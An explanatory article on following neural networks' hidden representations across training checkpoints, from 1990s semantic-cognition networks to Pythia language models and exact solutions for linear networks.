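# Following hidden representations across training checkpoints as a way to interpret neural networks

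## What does it mean to follow a network's representations through training?

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network's internal activity reflects about an input and which parts of the network produce a given output. Most of this research examines only the finished network. Some researchers instead save copies of a network while it trains, take the same measurements on every copy, and study how the measurements change. Cognitive scientists did this in the 1990s with small networks that learned facts about plants and animals. Researchers now use this approach on language models with billions of parameters, largely because a few developers publish the intermediate copies as well as the final one.

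### Networks, training and checkpoints

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by *weights*, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The result is the unit's *activation*. For a whole layer, the activations are h = f(Wx + b), where x is the list of inputs, W the table of weights, b the list of constants and f the nonlinear function. Units between the input and the output are *hidden units*, and the activations an input produces across them are that input's *hidden representation*. With 500 hidden units, the representation is a list of 500 numbers, or a point in a 500-dimensional space, which is why researchers speak of distances and directions.

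A network's activations depend on its input and on its weights, which are the same for every input. Training changes the weights, so following a representation through training means feeding in the same input at successive checkpoints and tracking how the point given by its activations moves.

Training starts from random weights. A *loss* function scores the network's output, with lower numbers for better outputs. For a language model, the loss on one token (a word or a piece of a word) is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In each *training step*, an algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss on a batch of examples, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. An *epoch* is one pass through the whole training set. Small experimental networks often train for thousands of epochs, but large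 language models go through most of their data about once, so researchers date events in their training by the number of steps taken or tokens processed.

A *seed* is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as its starting weights. Runs that differ only in their seeds are repeats of the same experiment. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. A *trajectory* is the sequence of values that a representation or measurement takes across checkpoints.

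Many of the studies on language models use Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI. The models all trained on the same data in the same order, and researchers can link each checkpoint to the exact data used up to that point (*Pythia*, 2023). Each model has 154 checkpoints, saved at step 0, at powers of two from 1 to 512, and then at every thousandth step up to 143,000 (Tigges and colleagues, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, 2024). Each step covers 2.1 million tokens, for a total of about 300 billion.

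### Inside a transformer

The Pythia models are transformers, like nearly all current language models. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the vector at each position as a *residual stream*. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so the stream at any depth is the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. If we ignore a rescaling step, each layer computes h′ = h + Attn(h) and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′). After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into a score for each possible next token.

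The Attn term is the sum of the outputs of several *attention heads*, which move information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. An induction head, for instance, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the score of the token that followed it, such as C after the sequence A B C A B. The MLP term is the output of a small conventional network that processes each position separately.

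Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the entire residual stream, and adjusting the matrices that read and write it to match, gives a model with exactly the same behaviour. The stream's individual coordinates therefore have no fixed meaning. This makes checkpoints harder to compare, because coordinate 212 at step 1,000 may be unrelated to coordinate 212 at step 100,000.

### Probes, features, circuits and ablation

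A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a property from hidden representations, such as whether a noun is plural. It usually computes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability. High accuracy shows that the representations contain the property in an easily readable form, but not that the network uses it. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) adds that a powerful enough probe may compute the property itself or memorise the labels.

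A *feature* is a direction in activation space that responds to a recognisable property of the input. Researchers look for directions because single units often respond to several unrelated things. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition, under which changing the feature must also change the related behaviour. Much published work uses the word before anyone has run that test, so it is safer to assume the looser sense.

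A *circuit* is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Ablation* means removing or replacing a component's output to measure how much the network depends on it. If zeroing an attention head's output stops the model from completing repeated sequences, the model needed that head, at least at that checkpoint and on those inputs.

### The basic procedure

To follow a network's representations through training, researchers run a fixed set of inputs through each checkpoint and record the activations at chosen layers and token positions. They then reduce the activations to a summary, such as a table of distances or a probe's accuracy, and compare the summaries across checkpoints. The Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, teaches a version of this in which students plot the trajectories and look for sudden changes, ideally ones that recur at a similar point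 in training with other seeds.

*Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) follows the representations of 288 items in Brocanto2, an artificial language, through the training of transformers with two hidden layers. At each checkpoint, the researchers recorded the vector at the last token of every item, in the embedding layer and in both hidden layers. For a pair of checkpoints, they subtracted each item's earlier vector from its later one to get a change vector Δ. They then computed the distance between Δᵢ and Δⱼ for every pair of items, which gave 41,328 distances. A small distance means that training moved the two items' vectors in much the same way. The researchers tested whether the pattern of distances was related to the models' performance on the same items. They repeated the analysis on 1,000 random draws of 12 checkpoints so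 that the result would not depend on a lucky selection.

The subtraction assumes that the coordinates mean the same thing at both checkpoints. This is reasonable for neighbouring checkpoints and less so for checkpoints far apart. Distances between items *within* one checkpoint avoid the problem, since a rotation leaves every distance unchanged.

The choice of checkpoints affects which changes a study can detect. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, recommends in *200 COP in MI: Analysing Training Dynamics* saving more checkpoints early in training, where more tends to happen. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) follows this pattern with Pythia, using 32 checkpoints, 20 of them from before step 10,000, in the first 7% of the run. Barez and colleagues report that induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in the models where researchers first studied them. At Pythia's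 2.1 million tokens per step, that window would run from about step 1,200 to step 2,400, which includes only one public checkpoint, at step 2,000. Pythia's models may form induction heads at a different time, but a change of that length could look like a single jump on the public schedule even if it was gradual.

The procedure also needs a few checks. One is to confirm that the checkpoint files are intact. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, found a corrupted set of public checkpoints for the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters by comparing digital fingerprints of the weight files. Another is to measure the untrained network, because some interpretability methods give plausible-looking results even on random weights (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). A structure that is already there at step 0 may therefore come from the inputs or the method. The last is to repeat the analysis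 with other seeds. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, could do this because Pythia includes nine training runs with different seeds. They studied how models tell apart the senses of ambiguous words and found that the layers with the most important heads varied from seed to seed, so a statement about "the head in layer 3" would have described only one run.

### Four things to follow

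The simplest approach is to track the similarities among items. At each checkpoint, the researcher measures the distances between the representations of, say, a robin, a salmon and an oak. If plants separate from animals before birds separate from fish, the trajectory shows *progressive differentiation*, in which representations split into broad groups first and finer groups later. This method requires no prior guess about what the network encodes, but each distance combines all dimensions, so a small change that strongly affects behaviour may barely alter it.

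To follow *properties that a probe can read*, the researcher must name the property in advance and supply labels. The researcher must also choose between reusing one probe and training a new one at each checkpoint. A probe trained at one checkpoint gets worse when reused at another, as Barez and colleagues note. The drop alone does not show whether the information is gone or has only moved to another direction. Training a new probe at every checkpoint settles that, but the trajectory then no longer follows a single direction.

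Tracking *individual features* gives a finer picture. Researchers often find these features with a sparse autoencoder, a model that represents activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary. It can find properties that nobody thought to label. The main difficulty is deciding whether a feature at step 5,000 is the same as one at step 50,000.

Finally, a researcher can follow *the components or the loss geometry behind a behaviour*, which concern the network's mechanisms more than its representations in the strict sense. They may ablate the same attention heads at every checkpoint and plot how much the behaviour depends on each one. Or they may estimate the *local learning coefficient* (LLC), a measure of how tightly the data constrain the network's weights near their current values. The LLC can show that something in the network has reorganised even when the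 researcher has no hypothesis about what, but identifying what changed requires further investigation.

### What a learning curve leaves out

Plotting loss or accuracy against training time takes far less work than following representations, and for many purposes it is enough. But a loss curve averages over many different predictions. Biderman and colleagues cite work in which a smooth overall curve hid abrupt gains in particular skills, which appeared only after the researchers split the loss by type of example. Better behavioural measurements can fix this problem, but they can't reveal everything a loss curve leaves out.

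A network can change internally while its behaviour stays the same. The standard example is grokking, in which a small network gets its training examples right early on but begins to succeed on new ones only much later. Nanda describes a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo a fixed number. Its performance on new examples stayed flat for a long time, then jumped. He and his collaborators first worked out the finished network's algorithm, which relies on trigonometric identities. They then measured, across the checkpoints, how well the network did on its training data without the general algorithm and how well it did overall without the memorised answers. The general algorithm had been growing throughout the plateau, but the memorised answers masked its effect until the network shed them, which produced the jump. Measurements like these, which are computed from a network's internals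 and track a mechanism as it forms, are called *progress measures*.

A learning curve also doesn't show information that is present in the network but has no effect on its answers. Xun tested six Pythia models at eight checkpoints each, on four families of tasks, and scored the probes and the models' own answers on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes scored at least 0.99 at step 1,000 in every model. The answers of the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters, started at 0.524 and passed 0.9 only at the final checkpoint. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had an effect no different from that of a random push in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint.

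The large gap between probe accuracy and the network's answers is good evidence that a network doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can read from it. It is weaker evidence about when the representations formed, because the probes had already reached their ceiling at the earliest checkpoint, step 1,000. There was also no untrained network for comparison, so a near-perfect probe might be picking up something that was easy to read from the prompts before any training. The failed pushes are limited evidence too, since they covered only one direction at one site, and the network may use the same information in another form.

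### Two reasons to study development

Barez and colleagues separate two aims that are often studied with the same checkpoints and plots. One is to explain development itself. For example, language models acquire words in an order that depends mainly on how frequent the words are in the training text, whereas for children concreteness and word length matter as well. This finding about learning would be interesting even if nobody ever examined the final network. Naomi Saphra, who has argued for this kind of research for years, described the contrast in the Quanta Magazine article *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* as one between how a model works and why it works that way.

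In the other, researchers use development as a tool for interpreting the network itself. Barez and colleagues describe a study that estimated a version of the LLC for each attention head of a two-layer transformer throughout training. Heads with the same function had similarly shaped curves, and the analysis led to a previously undescribed circuit for common multi-token phrases. But the heads also fell into groups by their final values alone, so it is hard to tell how much of the discovery depended on the training history.

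Nanda finds training dynamics interesting but doubts that understanding a finished model generally requires studying them, unless models turn out to be full of "vestigial organs" left over from early training. He advises understanding the final model first, which is the order followed in the grokking work. Saphra herself grants in *Interpretability Creationism* (2023) that simple claims, such as that a neuron responds to a certain property, require no training history.

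In principle, there is a good argument for Nanda's view. The finished weights determine how the network responds to any input, so someone with a complete account of them would learn nothing more about its present computation from earlier checkpoints. But no one has such an account of a large language model. *Final-network analysis*, which uses only the weights and activations of the finished network, usually produces a partial explanation and some rival explanations that fit the same evidence. The training record's value for the second aim therefore depends on how often it can rule out rivals that no practical test on the finished network can.

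## How did the semantic networks of the 1990s show concepts forming?

The first networks that learned facts about people, plants and animals had a few dozen units each, so researchers could print the important weights on a page. These networks are a useful test of what a record of training adds, because researchers could already examine nearly everything about the finished network.

### Hinton's family trees

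The work depended on back-propagation, which calculates how to change each weight by passing error measures backwards from the output layer. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) used it to test whether a network would develop sensible hidden representations without anyone designing them. He drew up two family trees of the same shape, one with 12 English people and one with 12 Italians. The trees gave 104 facts, such as "Colin's father is James", using 12 relationships that included father, aunt and nephew. Given a person and a relationship, the network had to name the other person.

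Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input showed that two people were related or that both were English. These units fed six hidden units. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts for 1,500 passes and then examined the weights from the person units to the hidden units. One hidden unit mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another responded to a person's generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and a third responded to the branch of the family. The training facts never mentioned any of these properties. No hidden unit encoded the person's sex. Hinton thought this was probably because words like "aunt" already determine the sex of the answer. He trained the network twice from different starting weights, and it got all four withheld facts right in one run and three in the other.

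This final-network analysis worked well. Hinton had made it easier by shrinking every weight by 0.2% after each update, so the weights still large at the end were those that helped to reduce the error. He also trained for longer than the task required. Without the shrinkage, 573 passes were enough to bring the error close to zero. But he published only the final weights, which don't show whether the network separated the nationalities before the generations or both at once.

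### A network examined while it learned

In the balance-beam task, the main question is the order in which changes happen during learning. A child sees weights hanging from pegs on either side of a pivot and predicts which side will go down. The psychologist Robert Siegler found that about 90% of the children he tested gave answers that fit one of four rules. Children at Rule 1 consider only the amount of weight. At Rule 2 they also consider distance from the pivot, but only when the weights are equal. At Rule 3 they always consider both, but are unsure when the two conflict. At Rule 4, the correct rule, they multiply weight by distance. Children seem to jump from rule to rule, which is hard to explain if they learn in small steps.

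In 1989, the cognitive scientist James McClelland built a network that learned in small steps but still passed through similar stages. The network, described in *Nature, Nurture, and Connections* (McClelland and Jenkins, 1991), had 20 input units, two hidden units for weight, two for distance, and one output unit for each side of the beam. The training problems varied in weight more often than in distance, on the assumption that the same is true of children's experience. After every epoch of 100 problems, the network took a 24-item test adapted from Siegler's. Over four runs, excluding an initial period, its answers fitted one of the four rules on 85% of the tests.

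McClelland and Jenkins then looked at the weights of one run at four points.

| Epoch | Answers | Connections for weight | Connections for distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No systematic response | Random | Random |
| 20 | Rule 1 | Encode which side is heavier | Almost unchanged |
| 40 | Rule 1 | Much stronger | Partly organised, too weak to change an answer |
| 100 | Both cues count | Strong | Strong, slightly behind weight |

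Between epochs 20 and 40, the network's answers continued to follow Rule 1 while its distance connections developed. To test whether this mattered, McClelland and Jenkins gave the network the same extra training from each of the two points, using problems in which weight and distance conflict. Its performance gradually fell back to random when the training started from epoch 20, but it moved to Rule 2 after one pass through the problems when the training started from epoch 40. Siegler had found much the same in children who all followed Rule 1, with the eight-year-olds learning from conflict problems and most five-year-olds failing to.

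The hidden change therefore had a measurable effect that the rule scores did not show, though a finer behavioural measure might have shown it. The scoring counted any difference below 0.333 between the two outputs as a prediction of balance, so distance could already have been shifting the outputs slightly at epoch 40 without changing any answers.

A second version of the model, developed by Jenkins, came closer to showing cause and effect. It started with perfect Rule 1 behaviour and no knowledge of distance. Forty epochs of training on conflict problems left its answers unchanged. Jenkins went back to the starting point and first trained only the distance part of the network to tell whether the left distance was greater, the right was greater or the two were equal. This did not change the network's predictions about the beam either, but when he then repeated the conflict training, the network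 moved to Rule 3.

The hidden activations fitted this explanation. Before any distance training, 15 different distance settings gave almost the same activations, so their points overlapped in a plot. After training on distance alone, they formed three clusters, for left, right and equal. Conflict training alone produced no such clusters. Because Jenkins had changed the representation directly, the result is better evidence that the representation mattered than a correlation alone would be.

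Back-propagation also explains why small steps can produce a sudden change. It gives each hidden unit *h* an error signal:

δₕ = f′(xₕ) Σₒ wₒₕ δₒ

Here xₕ is the unit's total input, f′ is the slope of its activation function at that input, wₒₕ is the weight from the unit to output *o*, and δₒ is the error signal at that output. The weight from input *i* to the hidden unit changes by ε aᵢ δₕ, where aᵢ is the input's activation and ε is a small constant. When the outgoing weights are close to zero, so is δₕ, and the incoming weights hardly change. The outgoing weights also learn slowly at first, because the hidden unit's activity is only weakly related to the correct output and successive changes cancel. Once either set of weights has some structure, the other learns faster, and learning speeds up overall.

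McClelland and Jenkins say that the stages were much less clear if the network did not process weight and distance separately before combining them. This separation also made the network easier to interpret, because the researchers knew in advance which hidden units to examine for each cue.

### Eight items, four relations

The main example from this period is a network that David Rumelhart, one of the inventors of back-propagation, designed around 1990 to learn the contents of a hierarchical database of living things. The database stored each fact at the most general level where it held, so "has feathers" was stored under *bird*, and *robin* inherited it. Rumelhart wanted to show that a network with no explicit hierarchy could learn the same facts.

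Rogers and McClelland (2003), in *Semantic Cognition*, studied an adapted version in detail. It has eight items (pine, oak, rose, daisy, robin, canary, sunfish and salmon) and four relations (*isa*, *is*, *can* and *has*). The input is one item and one relation, and the output is a set of 36 attributes. For *canary can*, the network should switch on *grow*, *move*, *fly* and *sing* and leave all other attributes off. Each epoch covers all 32 item–relation pairs in random order.

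Each item unit connects to the same eight *representation units*. These feed a further hidden layer, which also receives the relation and feeds the attributes. An item therefore has the same pattern across the representation units whichever relation goes with it. As in Hinton's network, the input doesn't encode similarity, so a pine is no closer to an oak than to a salmon. Any similarity between two patterns, beyond what the starting weights produce by chance, must come from training.

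Rogers and McClelland stopped training at several points, presented the eight items one at a time and recorded the eight activations for each. At epoch 50 the patterns were nearly identical, with activations around 0.5. By epoch 100 the plants differed clearly from the animals, but the finer groups had not formed, and the oak's pattern was closer to the rose's than to the pine's. By epoch 150 the two trees, the two flowers, the two birds and the two fish had paired up correctly within the larger groups. This splitting of broad groups into finer ones is called progressive differentiation. Training continued until about epoch 3,500, when every output was within 0.1 of its target.

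The order of the splits seems more reliable than the epochs at which they happen. The simulation repeats one from 1995, which used smaller starting weights and slightly different targets. In the 1995 run, plants and animals were separate at epoch 200 while the finer groups were still mixed, and the full hierarchy was visible at epoch 500.

### From activations to trees and paths

Sixty-four activations per checkpoint are hard to interpret by eye, so Rogers and McClelland reduced them to Euclidean distances between items. Each distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between two items' activations.

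Suppose, with invented activations on three units instead of eight, that early in training oak gives (0.5, 0.6, 0.4), pine (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) and salmon (0.6, 0.5, 0.5). The distance from oak to pine is √(0² + 0.1² + 0²) = 0.10, and from oak to salmon it is √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.17. Later, the patterns are (0.9, 0.8, 0.2), (0.8, 0.8, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.9). All three have changed a lot, but the two trees have changed in similar ways, so oak is now about 0.14 from pine and about 1.17 from salmon.

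*Hierarchical clustering* turns such distances into a tree. The algorithm joins the two closest items into a group, then keeps joining the closest remaining items or groups until only one group is left. The height of each join shows the distance between the things it joins. This height matters because the algorithm produces a tree from any set of distances, even random ones. At epoch 50 it produced a tree, but the joins were so low that the groupings meant nothing.

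A tree describes only one checkpoint, so Rogers and McClelland used *multidimensional scaling* to show movement. This method places points on a flat page, matching the original distances between them as closely as possible. They took the eight patterns at ten equally spaced times during the first 1,500 epochs and scaled all 80 vectors together. Lines joining each item's points trace its path. The items start close together, divide into plants and animals, divide again into the four smaller groups, and finally separate from their nearest neighbours.

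Scaling checkpoints together is reasonable within a single run of a network this small because each unit applies its own nonlinear function, so the coordinates can't rotate freely as they can in a residual stream. Comparing separate runs or much larger networks requires other similarity measures. The paths have ten points over 1,500 epochs, about 150 epochs apart, so they can't show what happened between epochs 100 and 150, when the finer groups appeared in the cluster trees. They do show how long the distances kept growing after the groupings were correct.

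### Testing an explanation against the path

A picture of groups splitting does not explain why they split in that order. Rogers and McClelland wanted to know why the items didn't move in straight lines to their final positions, which would have made every distinction grow at once.

Their explanation starts from the fact that all eight items have nearly the same pattern at first. All items share the weights leading forward from the representation units, so a change that helps with one item affects the others. For an attribute that every item has, such as *can grow*, the changes add up. For *can fly*, a change that helps with the robin makes the output for the salmon worse, and training on the salmon reverses it.

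This cancelling doesn't affect the weights from the item units, because each item has its own. The plants share several attributes that no animal has, so their error signals push their patterns in roughly the same direction, and the animals' signals push the other way. These weak pushes accumulate until the patterns for plants and animals differ slightly. That difference lets the forward weights switch on *can move* for animals only. As those weights grow, they carry more error back to the representation units, as in the balance-beam model, and the two groups separate quickly. Birds and fish still have almost the same pattern at this point, but they separate later through the same process.

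To check this account, Rogers and McClelland plotted three kinds of measurement on the same time axis:

- the average distances between plants and animals, between birds and fish, and between the robin and the canary;
- the average size of the error signals that reached the representation units from the attributes behind each of those distinctions, with the canary as input;
- the activation of particular attributes for the canary, such as *can move*, *has wings* and *can sing*.

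If the explanation is right, the error from attributes like *can move* should be strongest while plants and animals are separating and fade once the network gets those attributes right. The curves showed both patterns. During this first separation, the average error from these attributes was much stronger than the error from attributes such as *can fly* or *can sing*.

The simpler explanation that the network learns common attributes first does not fit the order in which it learned about the canary. It learned that the canary has wings before it learned that the canary is yellow, although *has wings* applies to only two items and *is yellow* applies to three, the canary, the daisy and the sunfish. Wings go together with feathers, flying and being a bird, whereas the yellow items belong to different groups. *Is yellow* followed nearly the same time course as *can sing*, which applies to the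 canary alone. Frequency had only a slight effect, on how active an attribute was within a given level of differentiation.

The network was fastest to learn the attributes shared by all eight items, such as *can grow*, but these attributes contributed almost nothing to the differences between its representations. Someone who watched only the outputs would see rapid learning while the network still represented the items almost identically.

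Rogers and McClelland also found the order of the splits in the training data. They calculated how each pair of attributes varied together across the eight items and broke the resulting table into eigenvectors, sets of weightings that account for successive parts of the pattern. The first separated plants from animals, the second birds from fish and the third trees from flowers. Later ones picked out individual items. This sequence closely matched the network's development, and later mathematical work derived this kind of staged learning in simpler networks.

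This is stronger evidence than a sequence of cluster trees, because the explanation made predictions about quantities that the trees do not contain. Still, the three sets of curves are only observations, and a more direct test would block the error from attributes such as *can move* and check whether plants and animals still separated first. The gap between observing a pattern and showing its cause is smaller here than it would be in most studies, because the training algorithm calculates the weight changes from the error signals.

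### What the final tree leaves out

The cluster tree of the trained network shows which items have similar representations and how far apart the groups are, but not when the groups formed. In this network, the groups split in order from the top of the tree to the bottom, though the tree alone doesn't establish that. If each item had moved in a straight line to its final position, all three levels would have emerged together and the final tree would have been the same.

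Another reason the final tree isn't strong evidence about how the network learns is that clustering the rows of the training data, without a network, gives the same nested groups. In Rogers and McClelland's table, the pine differs from the oak on 4 of the 36 attributes, from the rose on 12 and from the salmon on 17. All the other pairs of items follow this pattern closely enough to produce those groups.

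The causes of each split are also hard to recover from the finished network. The error from *can move* faded as the network learned to produce the right answer, so by the end it would be close to zero, with no sign that it had once driven the largest change in the representations. Finding these causes requires checkpoints, or at least the data and settings to rerun the training.

### Damaging the trained network

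One kind of test on the finished network did give results that resembled its training history. Rogers and McClelland were also interested in semantic dementia, a brain disease that gradually destroys knowledge of what words and objects mean. Patients tend to lose specific knowledge before general knowledge. Over 18 months, one patient who was repeatedly shown the same picture of an eagle called it a duck, then a bird twice, and finally a horse.

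To imitate this, Rogers and McClelland added random noise to the weights between the item units and the representation units. They ran 50 trials at each level of noise, testing the damaged network on every input and then restoring the original weights. The average activation of three attributes of the canary fell as follows.

| Noise | *can sing* (canary only) | *has wings* (birds) | *can move* (all animals) |
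|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 3.0 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| 4.5 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.58 |

Noise affected names in the same way, first removing the distinctions that the network had learned last. With the rose as input, Rogers and McClelland compared the activation of the correct name with that of its nearest competitor at each level of generality. At a noise level of 6.0, *rose* no longer had a higher activation than *daisy*. The lead of *flower* over *tree* had fallen to 0.15, but *plant* still led *animal* by 0.38. All three differences nearly vanished only at the highest noise level, 9.0.

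In this sense the finished network keeps an indirect trace of its development. Rogers and McClelland explain the order of loss by the size of the region in representation space where each attribute applies. The region for *is an animal* is large, so it takes a lot of noise to push the canary out of it. The region for *is a canary* is small, so a little noise is enough. This explanation depends only on the final positions of the items. A network that had reached the same positions by another path, with the same weights from there to the outputs, would lose its knowledge in the same order. The order of loss is therefore good evidence about the final geometry, but it is evidence about history only if we already have reason to think that the largest distances formed first.

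### How far the results reach

The set has only eight items, and its smallest groups have two members each. Rogers and McClelland point out that such a set can't be used to study why some birds are more typical than others, because two items are always equally far from their average. For most of their later simulations they used 21 items, including five land animals, and more attributes. The published curves also don't show how much the timing varies between random seeds.

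The data were made by hand from a hierarchy, so it isn't surprising that the network found that structure. Rogers and McClelland deny that the network has a general preference for broad categories. It first separates the groups with the most attributes that vary together. They expect that a broad but loose distinction, such as toys versus tools, would not produce the same early split. The simulations therefore support a claim about how this kind of learning responds to structured data, but they don't show that every network, or every subject, will develop from the general to the specific.

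In a control simulation with the larger set, Rogers and McClelland replaced the single cat with five cats, each with its own input unit but all with the same attributes, and the single dog with five dogs, most of which differed slightly. After training, the five cats had almost identical representations, as did Lassie and Laddie, the only two dogs with identical attributes. The other dogs were further apart. The network separated items only as far as their required outputs differed, even when they had separate input units.

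The last difficulty is that the representation units have no readable meaning of their own, whereas Hinton could name the property that some of his units encoded. In *Précis of Semantic Cognition*, a summary of their book, Rogers and McClelland (2007) say that inspecting the representation units alone cannot reveal what the network has learned. One has to give it an input and look at the response. The distances between patterns show that birds and fish have separated, but linking the separation to wings and gills required the outputs and the error signals that came from them. They could make this link because they had named the attribute that each of the 36 output units stood for, but a language model's outputs come with no such list of attributes.

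## Can the path tell apart networks that end up the same?

A network with a hidden layer and one without can learn in different orders and still end up giving exactly the same answers. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli derived a formula that predicts the whole trajectory for one simple class of networks before training starts. They used it in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) to explain why Rumelhart's network separated plants from animals before it separated birds from fish.

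The networks are *linear*, meaning their units pass on weighted sums without applying a nonlinear function. With one hidden layer, the output is ŷ = W₂W₁x, and without one it is ŷ = Wx. Since W₂W₁ is itself a matrix of weights, the hidden layer doesn't let the network compute anything new, but it does change how the network learns. This makes the pair a good test of what a trajectory can show.

### Splitting the data into modes

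In this theory, learning depends on a table of correlations between inputs and outputs, which records how strongly each attribute goes with each item. *Singular value decomposition* rewrites the table as a sum of simple patterns, or *modes*:

Σ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The list v gives each item a position on one dimension, for example positive for animals and negative for plants. The list u does the same for attributes, for example positive for *can move* and negative for *has roots*. The singular value s is the mode's strength.

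A small data set, adapted from one that Saxe and colleagues use, describes a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four can grow. The animals can move, the plants have roots, and each item has one attribute of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). If every item counts once, the modes are as follows.

| Mode | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all items share | + | + | + | + | 2.65 |
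| Animal or plant | + | + | − | − | 1.73 |
| Bird or fish | + | − | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Tree or flower | 0 | 0 | + | − | 1.00 |

The animal–plant mode is stronger than the two below it because it accounts for more of the table. Saxe and colleagues also found that broader splits had larger singular values in data from a model of evolution, in which attributes pass down a branching tree and occasionally change.

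### The same answers on two schedules

Let a(t) be the strength of a mode in the network's own input-output map at time t. With a hidden layer, a is the product of the mode's strength in the first layer and its strength in the second. As in the balance-beam network, each layer learns slowly while the other is weak. If the two start out equal, the result is

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ is a time constant set by the learning rate. The solution, starting from a small value a₀, is

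a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀).

This is an S-shaped curve that reaches half its final height at t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1). If a₀ is 0.01, a mode of strength 4 reaches that point at (τ/8) ln 399, or about 0.75τ, and a mode of strength 1 at (τ/2) ln 99, or about 2.3τ.

A network without a hidden layer has only one set of weights, so their growth doesn't depend on another set growing first. The equation is τ db/dt = s − b, and its solution is b(t) = s(1 − e^(−t/τ)) + b₀e^(−t/τ). The strength s now determines the curve's final height but has almost no effect on its timing, so both modes reach half their final strength at about 0.7τ. The next table gives each mode's strength as a percentage of its final value.

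| Time | Hidden layer, s = 4 | Hidden layer, s = 1 | No hidden layer, s = 4 | No hidden layer, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5τ | 12% | 3% | 40% | 40% |
| 1τ | 88% | 7% | 63% | 64% |
| 2τ | 100% | 36% | 87% | 87% |
| 3τ | 100% | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| 5τ | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |

The networks are easy to tell apart from a checkpoint at 1τ. By 5τ they give almost the same answers, and with further training they converge on the same map, at which point no test input can distinguish them.

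The networks also make different mistakes during training. In the four-item example, a network's answer to whether a salmon can fly depends on three of the modes. Once the network has learned everything, the mode for what all items share adds 0.25 to the answer, the animal–plant mode adds another 0.25 and the bird–fish mode subtracts 0.5, which gives the correct total of zero. A network with a hidden layer learns the two positive contributions first. If every mode starts at 0.01, its answer rises to about 0.3 before falling back. The answer of a network without a hidden layer stays close to zero throughout. Saxe and colleagues proved that a network without a hidden layer cannot make such temporary errors, which children also make.

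All of this is visible in the outputs, so a researcher who saved only the outputs at each checkpoint could still tell the networks apart. But the hidden layer gives an earlier signal, because an item's position along a mode there is proportional to √a, while its effect on the output is proportional to a. At 1τ, the weaker mode has reached 7% of its final strength in the outputs, but the items are already 26% of the way to their final separation along that mode in the hidden layer.

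### Would the final weights have been enough?

The path can tell this pair apart, but so can anyone who opens the files, because one network has two tables of weights and the other has one. A more demanding comparison uses two networks with the same architecture.

The formula allows a different starting value for each mode. Suppose network A starts both modes at 0.01, as above, while network B starts the strong mode at one billionth and the weak one at 0.1. Network B reaches half strength on the weak mode at 1.1τ and on the strong mode only at 2.8τ, the reverse of A's order. If the layers start balanced and the hidden units line up the same way, A and B converge to identical weights, so analyzing the final networks can't recover the order in which they learned the modes. Network B is contrived, but an ordinary change in the scale of the starting weights can't be recovered either. Starting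 both modes at 0.0001 instead of 0.01 delays the half-strength points to 1.3τ for the strong mode and 4.6τ for the weak one, without changing the final weights.

Other parts of a network's history survive in its final weights. In a linear network that learns in very small steps, the difference between the squared sizes of neighbouring layers never changes. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) extends this conservation law approximately to nonlinear networks near the start of training. If a mode of strength 4 ends with a weight of 2 in each layer, the layers began equal in size. If it ends with 4 in one layer and 1 in the other, their squares must have differed by 15 at the start. Shrinking the weights during training, as Hinton did, gradually erases this difference.

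The similarities among hidden representations can also depend on the size of the starting weights. Saxe and colleagues trained two networks from different small random weights. Individual units responded differently in the two networks, but the similarities between items were nearly identical. When the networks started from large random weights, they again learned the same input-output map, but the similarities between items differed from one network to the other.

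Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) show in *Not all solutions are created equal* that a wide range of hidden representations can produce the same input-output map, because the next layer can undo any invertible transformation of the hidden layer, not only a rotation. For example, they chose weights that arranged the items of a semantic hierarchy in the shape of an elephant, and the network still answered correctly. But among the solutions with the smallest possible weights, the training data alone determine the similarities between hidden representations, so the final similarities contain no information about the path the network took.

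With larger weights, a network's hidden representations can retain a trace of its past, but that trace is hard to interpret. Braun and colleagues also moved a network's weights at random among equally good solutions, which changed its hidden representations continuously while its outputs stayed fixed. An unusual set of similarities among representations could therefore come from the starting weights or from later drift. Checkpoints could distinguish the two, since drift would appear after the loss had stopped falling.

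### What the exact solution assumes

The formula requires linear units, small steps, small and balanced starting weights, and *whitened* inputs, which are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. Most natural data are not whitened, but inputs are whitened up to a constant scale when each item has its own input unit and all items are presented equally often.

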